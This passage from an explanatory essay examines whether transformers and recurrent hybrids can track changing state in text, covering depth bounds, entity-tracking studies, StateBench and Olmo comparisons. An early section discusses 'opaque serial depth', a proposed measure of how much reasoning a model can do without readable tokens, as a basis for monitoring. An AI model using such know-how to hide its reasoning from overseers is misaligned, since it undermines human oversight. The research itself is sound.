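| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The length of the text contributes less than 4% of each total. Nearly all the depth comes from the fixed stack of layers.

The results depend on what counts as readable. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a rule in a September 2026 blog post and then in a paper that November. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a token as a break in the opaque computation if it meets three conditions. Pretraining must have taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that point, such as text, code or images. The model must output only tokens it learned in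 this way there. And developers must not have changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. Reinforcement learning doesn't affect the classification, even if it makes the reasoning hard to read in practice. Developers can therefore calculate opaque serial depth from a model's design before they train it.

Sheffield and colleagues find that, in models with public weights, this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Latent feedback could increase it sharply, because it passes top-layer vectors back into the model without first converting them to readable tokens.

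It is less clear how low a limit on depth must be to rule anything out. The essay on Astra cites a proposal by the researcher Fabien Roger that a model relies mainly on text if it performs no more than 100,000 serial operations without passing through words. Roger estimates that one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400. Geoffrey Irving replies that, according to experts on circuit complexity, a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. The five-cup problem supports Irving's view. Suitable weights can follow a million swaps with only 85 layers, so a limit in the thousands rules out very little in a world with five objects.

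### Room for a state

Recurrence over tokens can supply a premise that the prediction argument lacks for transformers. A classical RNN has enough depth to reach low loss on arbitrarily long lists of swaps. If it predicted them optimally, the theorem that Shai and colleagues cite would imply that its hidden state contains all the information from past tokens that helps predict future ones. But recurrence only makes a sustained internal state possible. Whether a particular model has one depends on what it learned and how well its state survives repeated updates.

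Correct answers alone don't show that a recurrent model tracks state. Mozer and colleagues describe a game in which a model is supposed to think of a number from 1 to 100 and answer each guess with "higher" or "lower". Google's Gemini 3 Fast answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70, which fits no number. A recurrent model could choose a number at the start and keep it in its hidden state. But a model can also play perfectly without choosing a number, as long as each answer is consistent with the earlier ones. To tell which a model is doing, researchers would have to decode the number from the hidden state while several numbers still fit the answers, then change it there and see whether the later answers changed to match.

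## How often natural text needs deep composition

A transformer's inability to follow long shuffles doesn't hurt its predictions on texts that contain none. Most texts seem easier to follow than a list of cup swaps. Writers often repeat the current state, and they seldom let many changes pass between two mentions of the same fact. The changes usually replace an old value with a new one, whereas a swap keeps both values and exchanges their places.

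### Finding the latest value

Suppose that in a story, Clara puts a letter in her desk. In the evening she takes it to the kitchen, where her brother finds it on the table and hides it in the piano. The next morning she opens the piano and finds something inside. The letter has been in three places, but only the last one matters for predicting what she finds, and the same would be true after a thousand moves. A constant-depth circuit can find the last place by checking in parallel whether each sentence gives the letter a new place and no later sentence does. The story also mentions the piano twice, so a reader who missed the first mention can infer where the letter was from the second.

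If a letter is inside a piano and removal men take the piano to an auction house, the letter goes with it. A model can locate the letter with two lookups, one to find that it is in the piano and one to find where the piano is. The number of lookups depends on how deeply the containers are nested, not on how often anything has moved.

Much program code works the same way:

```
price = 12
count = 3
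price = 15
total = price * count
```

The total is 45, and the first line has no effect on it. A long calculation in which each line uses the previous line's result could need far more depth, but source code rarely includes the results of running it. A sorting program may swap entries of a list a million times, but its source code contains the swap once, inside a loop, and usually doesn't show the sorted list, so a model can predict such code well without executing it.

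Human readers also have trouble with many simultaneous changes. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, gave 48 people up to 40 seconds to read a short story and then asked where an object had ended up. When people had to name the place themselves, accuracy fell from 87% for one object in one place to 65% for three objects moving among three places. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. Writers who want readers to keep up therefore have a reason to limit what readers must track, though the study did not examine how people write.

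Language models have little trouble with these stories. Drożdż and Heilbron found human-level accuracy in a model with 410 million parameters, and two models with about 70 billion parameters stayed near 100% accuracy even with four objects and four places. The stories contain only a few moves, so the bound gives no reason to expect failure.

If most text is like this, a transformer can reach low loss on it, which restores the premise that the bound removed from the prediction argument. But low loss on such text shows only that a model can find the latest value and combine a few updates, not that it could follow a long series of updates that all matter.

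### Boxes, variables and chess pieces

In 2023, Kim and Schuster introduced an early test of whether language models follow changes in a text. As *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) describes it, the text lists the contents of seven boxes and then 1 to 12 operations that change them, and the model has to state what each box contains at the end. If no operation affects a box, the model can copy the answer from the first sentence, so the researchers score those cases separately.

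Models trained on text alone failed the task even with 175 billion parameters. The first model to succeed was GPT-3.5, which had also trained heavily on code. Drożdż and Heilbron suspect that part of the difficulty comes from the task's artificial format, which resembles a program more than a story.

The depth bound doesn't account for results on the boxes task. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill and colleagues point out that the task in this format is not NC1-complete. An operation such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" names both the object and its new box, so the latest operation that mentions the apple determines where it is. That would no longer be true if operations could swap the contents of two boxes without naming the objects inside.

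Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied how models solve the boxes task. They trained linear probes on the last token before the answer in CodeLlama-13B, a model specialised in code. They trained one set to identify the box each object was in. For objects the text had mentioned, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. They trained another set to identify only whether an object was in the box the question asked about, and these were right nearly 90% of the time, with chance at about 50%. The box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers, which they would have if the model applied one operation per layer.

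The model thus seems to collect the relevant facts in parallel only after the question appears. Tang and colleagues suggest that models have little need to update a state step by step when every operation names its object. This shortcut leads to errors because, when the text describes removing an object from a box, the model marks that object as one not to mention for any box. The researchers used this to predict new kinds of error, which they then confirmed. A model can therefore give mostly correct answers about a changing situation without having a representation of the whole situation that a linear probe can find.

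Some formats do require permutations. Programs can swap variables, as in "a, c = c, a", and then test one of their values. Chess can too, depending on the notation. Merrill and colleagues prove that tracking the board in chess is NC1-complete if each move is written only as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. Their proof starts from a board with a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8. Six black moves exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, while a white piece steps back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar sequences for other pairs of squares can carry out any list of swaps, and whether the rook ends on a8 depends on the whole list.

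Standard notation may make tracking easier because it names the kind of piece. In "Nf3", the N means knight, so apart from special moves such as castling, the last move to or from a square shows what stands there. If the notation gives only squares, a model has to trace the piece back through all of its earlier moves. However, the games in the proof are legal only if the players ignore the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw, and nobody plays them. A real game in the same notation could be much easier to track than the worst case.

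### Four kinds of update

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts updates into four levels of difficulty. For each level, the last column of the table gives the smallest of the report's three circuit classes known to contain every problem at that level.

| Update | Example | What determines the final value | Name of the level | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
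| Write once | let x = 4 | The only assignment | r-trivial | AC0 |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | The latest assignment | Aperiodic | AC0 |
| Self-increment | x = x + 5 | The latest assignment and everything added since | Soluble | TC0 |
| Swap or copy | x, y = y, x | Possibly every update, in order | General finite | NC1 |

Each level includes the ones above it. Self-increments here wrap around at a maximum. "Aperiodic" means that repeating an update eventually stops making a difference. For example, setting x to 2 twice has the same effect as setting it once. Repeatedly adding 5 on a dial with 60 positions is not aperiodic, because it returns to the start every 12 steps. "Soluble" means solvable. Copying belongs with swapping because a program with a spare variable can swap a and b by copying a into the spare, b into a, and the spare into b.

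The levels come from a 1965 theorem by Krohn and Rhodes, which states that a cascade of simple components can reproduce any system with finitely many states. In a cascade, each component's input may depend on the states of the components before it. The components are memory cells, which keep or overwrite their value, and simple groups, which don't break down any further. Systems at the overwrite level need only memory cells. Those at the self-increment level may also need dials with a prime number of positions. Only the last level needs components such as A5.

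All self-increment problems are in TC0. A circuit can find the latest assignment to x, add up every later increment and take the remainder. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* also proves that transformers with logarithmic precision and idealised attention can solve every problem at this level, using one layer for each memory cell and eight for each dial. Tracking four shuffled cups reduces to tracking three dials with two positions each and one with three, so this construction would use 32 layers for a sequence of any length. If TC0 and NC1 differ, these transformers can't solve any finite-state problem beyond this level.

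At fixed precision, transformers can solve only write-once problems and, depending on how the hardware rounds sums, perhaps some overwrite problems. Theorists also don't expect trained transformers to generalize to longer inputs on every overwrite problem. Transformers may therefore mishandle even the most common updates in ordinary stories when the text is long, for reasons unrelated to nonsolvable groups.

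### StateBench

The same researchers built a benchmark called StateBench to compare the four levels. Each problem has 2 to 16 variables with starting values and a list of 8 to 64,000 assignments. The researchers first generate a problem that mixes swaps with overwrites. They then turn it into three easier ones. For the self-increment and overwrite versions, they replace only the assignments that copy one variable into another. In the write-once version, every assignment sets its variable to that variable's starting value. Suppose a started at 8 and still holds 8, b holds 11, and the next assignment copies b into a:

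| Version | Replacement | Value of a afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Swap or copy | Copy b into a | 11 |
| Self-increment | Add 3 to a | 11 |
| Overwrite | Set a to 11 | 11 |
| Write once | Set a to its starting value | 8 |

All four versions have the same number of variables and the same positions for the assignments, so differences in accuracy reflect the kind of update. The benchmark presents each problem in six formats, including program code, spreadsheet cells, painted cubes and people who move between rooms. In the room format, a copy is written as "Taylor moves to Bob's current location". A sentence like this might appear once in a novel, but probably not a hundred times in a row.

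The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on lists of 8 to 256 assignments and tested them on lists of up to 64,000. Transformers learned the write-once and overwrite problems at the trained lengths but got worse on longer lists. Those with a standard position encoding kept working up to about ten times the training length, while those without one failed as soon as the lists got longer. Transformers did not fully learn the swap problems even at the trained lengths.

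Models with Gated DeltaNet layers, the recurrent layers used in Olmo Hybrid, stayed accurate on write-once, overwrite and self-increment problems at every length, and they learned the swap problems at the trained lengths. On longer swap problems, the versions with negative eigenvalues, which make an exact swap possible, stayed accurate up to about ten times the trained length. The versions without them failed as soon as the lists were longer than those in training.

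Layers without negative eigenvalues did surprisingly well on self-increments, given that earlier theory suggested they couldn't even track parity. The researchers show that rounding can get around this limit. In their example, a layer that rounds every product to the nearest 1/25 turns the state (9/25, 8/25) into (10/25, 7/25) and then back. With exact arithmetic, the same update would have no effect after the first time.

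Models pretrained on ordinary text did much worse. The test had five possible answers, and the researchers took each model's best score across the six formats. The seven-billion-parameter models Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid did well on write-once problems and reached about 90% on overwrite problems, with lower scores on long inputs. No model beat chance on swap problems at any length.

Olmo Hybrid failed even though its architecture can track swaps and smaller models with the same kind of layer learned to do so. It evidently didn't learn this skill in pretraining in a form it could use on StateBench. The simplest explanation is that the skill seldom helped it predict its training text, which fits the view that natural text rarely requires it. But the format also matters. Small models that were nearly perfect on write-once problems in one format were close to chance when the same problems described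 spreadsheet cells. A model might therefore have some ability to track swaps that doesn't show in any of the six formats.

The researchers also tested four commercial models released in September 2026: Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The models had to write out the final state instead of choosing it from a list. All four did well on write-once and overwrite problems, but on self-increment and swap problems their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

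Accumulated errors are a more likely cause of the failures on self-increments and swaps than the depth bound or input length alone. An overwrite erases earlier mistakes, while an error in a running total stays, and a model that gets 99.9% of updates right has only a 37% chance of getting 1,000 in a row right. The depth bound can't explain the failures on self-increments, because those problems are in TC0. It also can't explain the failures on swaps if the models reasoned in text before they answered, since written reasoning removes the limit on depth. Long inputs alone aren't the cause, because the same models handled overwrites at similar lengths.

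### How sensitive real programs are

StateBench uses CruxEval, a set of Python functions with sample inputs and correct outputs, to study which kinds of update matter in real code. It traces each program's execution, with loops written out in full, and measures the program's sensitivity, which is the share of steps at which changing a variable's value could change the final output.

In StateBench, the median sensitivity is 0.08 for write-once and overwrite problems, 0.76 for self-increment problems and 0.75 for swap problems. Most changes to an overwritten variable disappear at the next assignment, whereas a change to a running total carries through to the end. Most of the CruxEval programs had either very low or very high sensitivity. The researchers conclude that periodic state tracking, meaning counting or swapping, is important for evaluating natural code.

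This claim is based on a theorem about sensitivity, the number of steps that can change the answer. Sensitivity grows in proportion to the number of updates for periodic problems, but more slowly for aperiodic ones. High sensitivity on long inputs therefore rules out problems that need only overwriting.

High sensitivity doesn't show a need for nonsolvable composition. The parity of a list of bits has the highest possible sensitivity, since flipping any bit changes the answer, yet parity is in TC0. The medians for self-increments and swaps are nearly identical, which confirms that the measure doesn't distinguish between them. If every highly sensitive program in CruxEval only kept a running total, the results could look the same.

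High sensitivity in a short program may not even show that predicting its output requires counting. Suppose a function adds ten words to a list one at a time and then returns the list. Changing the list at any step changes the output, but a model can predict the output by copying the words in order. The theorem doesn't cover this program because it concerns how sensitivity grows with length in problems with a yes-or-no answer.

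CruxEval also requires models to predict the output of every function, but source code in ordinary training data seldom includes those outputs. Its programs show what executing code involves, but they don't measure how often predicting code requires executing it.

### Olmo Hybrid's gains in pretraining

Comparing architectures that differ in how well they can track state gives indirect evidence about natural text. Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss on web text as Olmo 3 with 35% fewer training tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer. The two models are nearly the same size, and Merrill and colleagues kept the training as similar as they could. If the gain came from tracking swaps, predicting natural text would have to require such tracking fairly often.

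In smaller experiments, they fitted the loss L of each architecture to a standard formula,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other quantities are constants. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, a difference larger than the statistical uncertainty. The other constants did not clearly differ. The number of tokens needed for a given loss is proportional to B^(1/β), so if everything else were equal, the lower B would save about 43% of the tokens.

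Merrill and colleagues offer a theory of why an architecture that can express more should learn faster, even on text that seems unrelated to state tracking. They start from an existing model in which predicting text consists of many separate tasks, some common and most rare. A network learns a task after seeing enough examples of it, and the average loss falls smoothly as the network learns more tasks. They then assume an architecture can express each task with probability 1 − ε. A task it can't express may need more examples, because the network has to approximate it with a large table of common cases.

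If expressible tasks take T examples and inexpressible ones take T′, and the network eventually predicts both equally well, B is proportional to

(1 − ε)T^β + εT′^β.

A more expressive architecture has a smaller ε and therefore a smaller B, while the exponents stay the same. This matches the experiments.

The formula also gives a rough idea of how common the inexpressible tasks would have to be, though the paper doesn't make this calculation. Suppose the hybrid can express every task. To explain the transformer's higher B, about 8% of tasks would have to be inexpressible by the transformer if each took 100 times as many examples, or about 0.7% if each took a million times as many. Nobody has shown that natural text contains that many inexpressible tasks. The theory assumes that they exist, so it can explain the gain but isn't evidence that state tracking caused it.

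A more direct calculation also makes long shuffles look like an unlikely cause of the difference in loss. The final losses of the two seven-billion-parameter models were 2.17 nats for Olmo 3 and 2.14 for Olmo Hybrid. If a model can track only the parity of a long shuffle of five objects, this adds at most about 5.9 bits, or 4.1 nats, to its total loss each time the text reports the full arrangement. To explain the 0.03 difference alone, the text would have to report a thoroughly shuffled arrangement about once every 140 tokens.

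### Removing the ability to swap

Merrill and colleagues also trained hybrids without negative eigenvalues. Their accuracy on artificial programs with 128 updates fell to 36%, compared with nearly 100% for the version with negative eigenvalues. The change made little difference on ordinary benchmarks. The table gives the average loss (lower is better), in bits per byte, on a set of maths, code and question-answering tasks.

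| Architecture | Can it track five cups at every length? | About 760 million parameters | About 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
| Hybrid with Mamba-2 | No, if TC0 ≠ NC1 | 0.732 | 0.698 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet, no negative eigenvalues | Unknown | 0.714 | 0.667 |
| Hybrid with Gated DeltaNet and negative eigenvalues | Yes | 0.717 | 0.669 |

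At both sizes, the version without negative eigenvalues was slightly ahead. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that this potentially disagrees with their theory, but note that Gated DeltaNet might be able to solve some NC1-complete problems even without negative eigenvalues, which would make the result consistent with the theory. But the version that did much worse at tracking swaps in practice still had nearly the whole advantage over the transformer, so swap tracking can't account for much of that advantage.

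The results for the Mamba-2 hybrids support the same conclusion. These models can't express problems outside TC0, yet they did better than transformers at all but the largest of the seven sizes tested. Recurrent layers can therefore improve predictions without enabling a model to express harder problems. The comparisons are not exact, because models in the same column differ somewhat in their actual number of parameters.

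Another possible explanation for the gain is that recurrent layers are better at learning updates that transformers can express but learn poorly. StateBench supports this explanation, since models with Gated DeltaNet handled overwrites and self-increments at lengths where transformers failed. In Olmo 3, three-quarters of the layers can attend only to a window of recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these layers with recurrent ones, which can carry information from the whole text, and this longer reach may also contribute to the gain. Merrill and colleagues mention more stable training as another possible factor.

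The benchmark scores don't clearly show a benefit from state tracking. Right after pretraining, Olmo Hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 in maths (27.0 against 23.3) but lower in code (17.1 against 19.6). Tracking variables should help most in code, but these tests mainly require models to write programs, and the hybrid overtook Olmo 3 in code after further training.

### Which tokens improve

*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared the losses of the same two models on each token of books, news, articles, code and web pages. In prose, the hybrid's loss was lower by an average of 0.038 natural units on content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 0.024 on function words, such as "the" and "of". A difference of 0.038 means the hybrid typically gave the correct word about 1.04 times the probability that the transformer did. The hybrid's advantage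 nearly disappeared where the text repeated a long phrase, because attention can copy the next word from the earlier occurrence. It was also smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones.

Li and Merrill hypothesize that recurrent layers help models follow a discourse. For example, a model might keep track of who has a book, because having one makes words about reading more likely. This usually requires only overwriting the previous holder with the new one, so the hypothesis could be true even if natural text never required composing a long sequence of swaps.

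The artificial tests leave the same question open. In one, the model reads a description of two people with different attributes, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and must then say which person has a certain attribute. The hybrid did clearly better than the transformer. But nothing changes in these texts after the first sentences, so the test measures how well a model remembers a fact, not how well it updates one.

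The averages also don't show how the advantage is distributed. An average of 0.038 could come from a slight improvement on nearly every content word or from a large improvement on one in a hundred. Only the second pattern would suggest that the transformer lacks something that a few predictions depend on.

### A measurement that would settle the question

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* leaves open where periodic updates occur in natural data and how much they contribute to the differences between architectures. To answer these questions, researchers would need to find predictions in real text that depend on a changing state. For each prediction, they would count the relevant updates since the text last stated that state and classify them as overwriting, counting or nonsolvable composition.

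Researchers could automate much of this measurement for code. Notebooks and software documentation often show a program together with its output. Researchers could run the program to find which earlier steps affect each printed value, then check whether the updates involved generate a nonsolvable group. Prose would need human annotators or a strong language model, and the number of long chains might be close to zero.

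The length of a chain of updates matters as much as the kind of update. The construction for ordinary transformers needs only 57 layers even for a text of 8,192 tokens that consists entirely of swaps. If nearly all chains in training data have fewer than ten updates, the bound has almost no effect on pretraining loss, whatever group the updates form.

The next step would be to compare transformer and hybrid losses on the selected tokens, as Li and Merrill did for parts of speech. In models with one billion parameters, they found that the largest gap between transformer and hybrid doubled, from about 0.06 to 0.12, when they counted only selected content words that did not complete a repeated phrase. A filter for long chains of swaps could be far more specific. If limited depth is the cause, a transformer's extra loss should grow with the number of swaps since the last restatement and shrink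 with more layers. Hybrids with negative eigenvalues should do better on these tokens than hybrids without them. All of these effects should be weaker for overwrites at the same distance.

Researchers could also test directly whether missing state causes the difference in loss between the transformer and a model that can track swaps, by inserting a sentence that states the current arrangement just before the prediction. If the sentence lowers the transformer's loss much more than the other model's, the transformer was probably missing the state. If it helps both equally, the difference has another cause.
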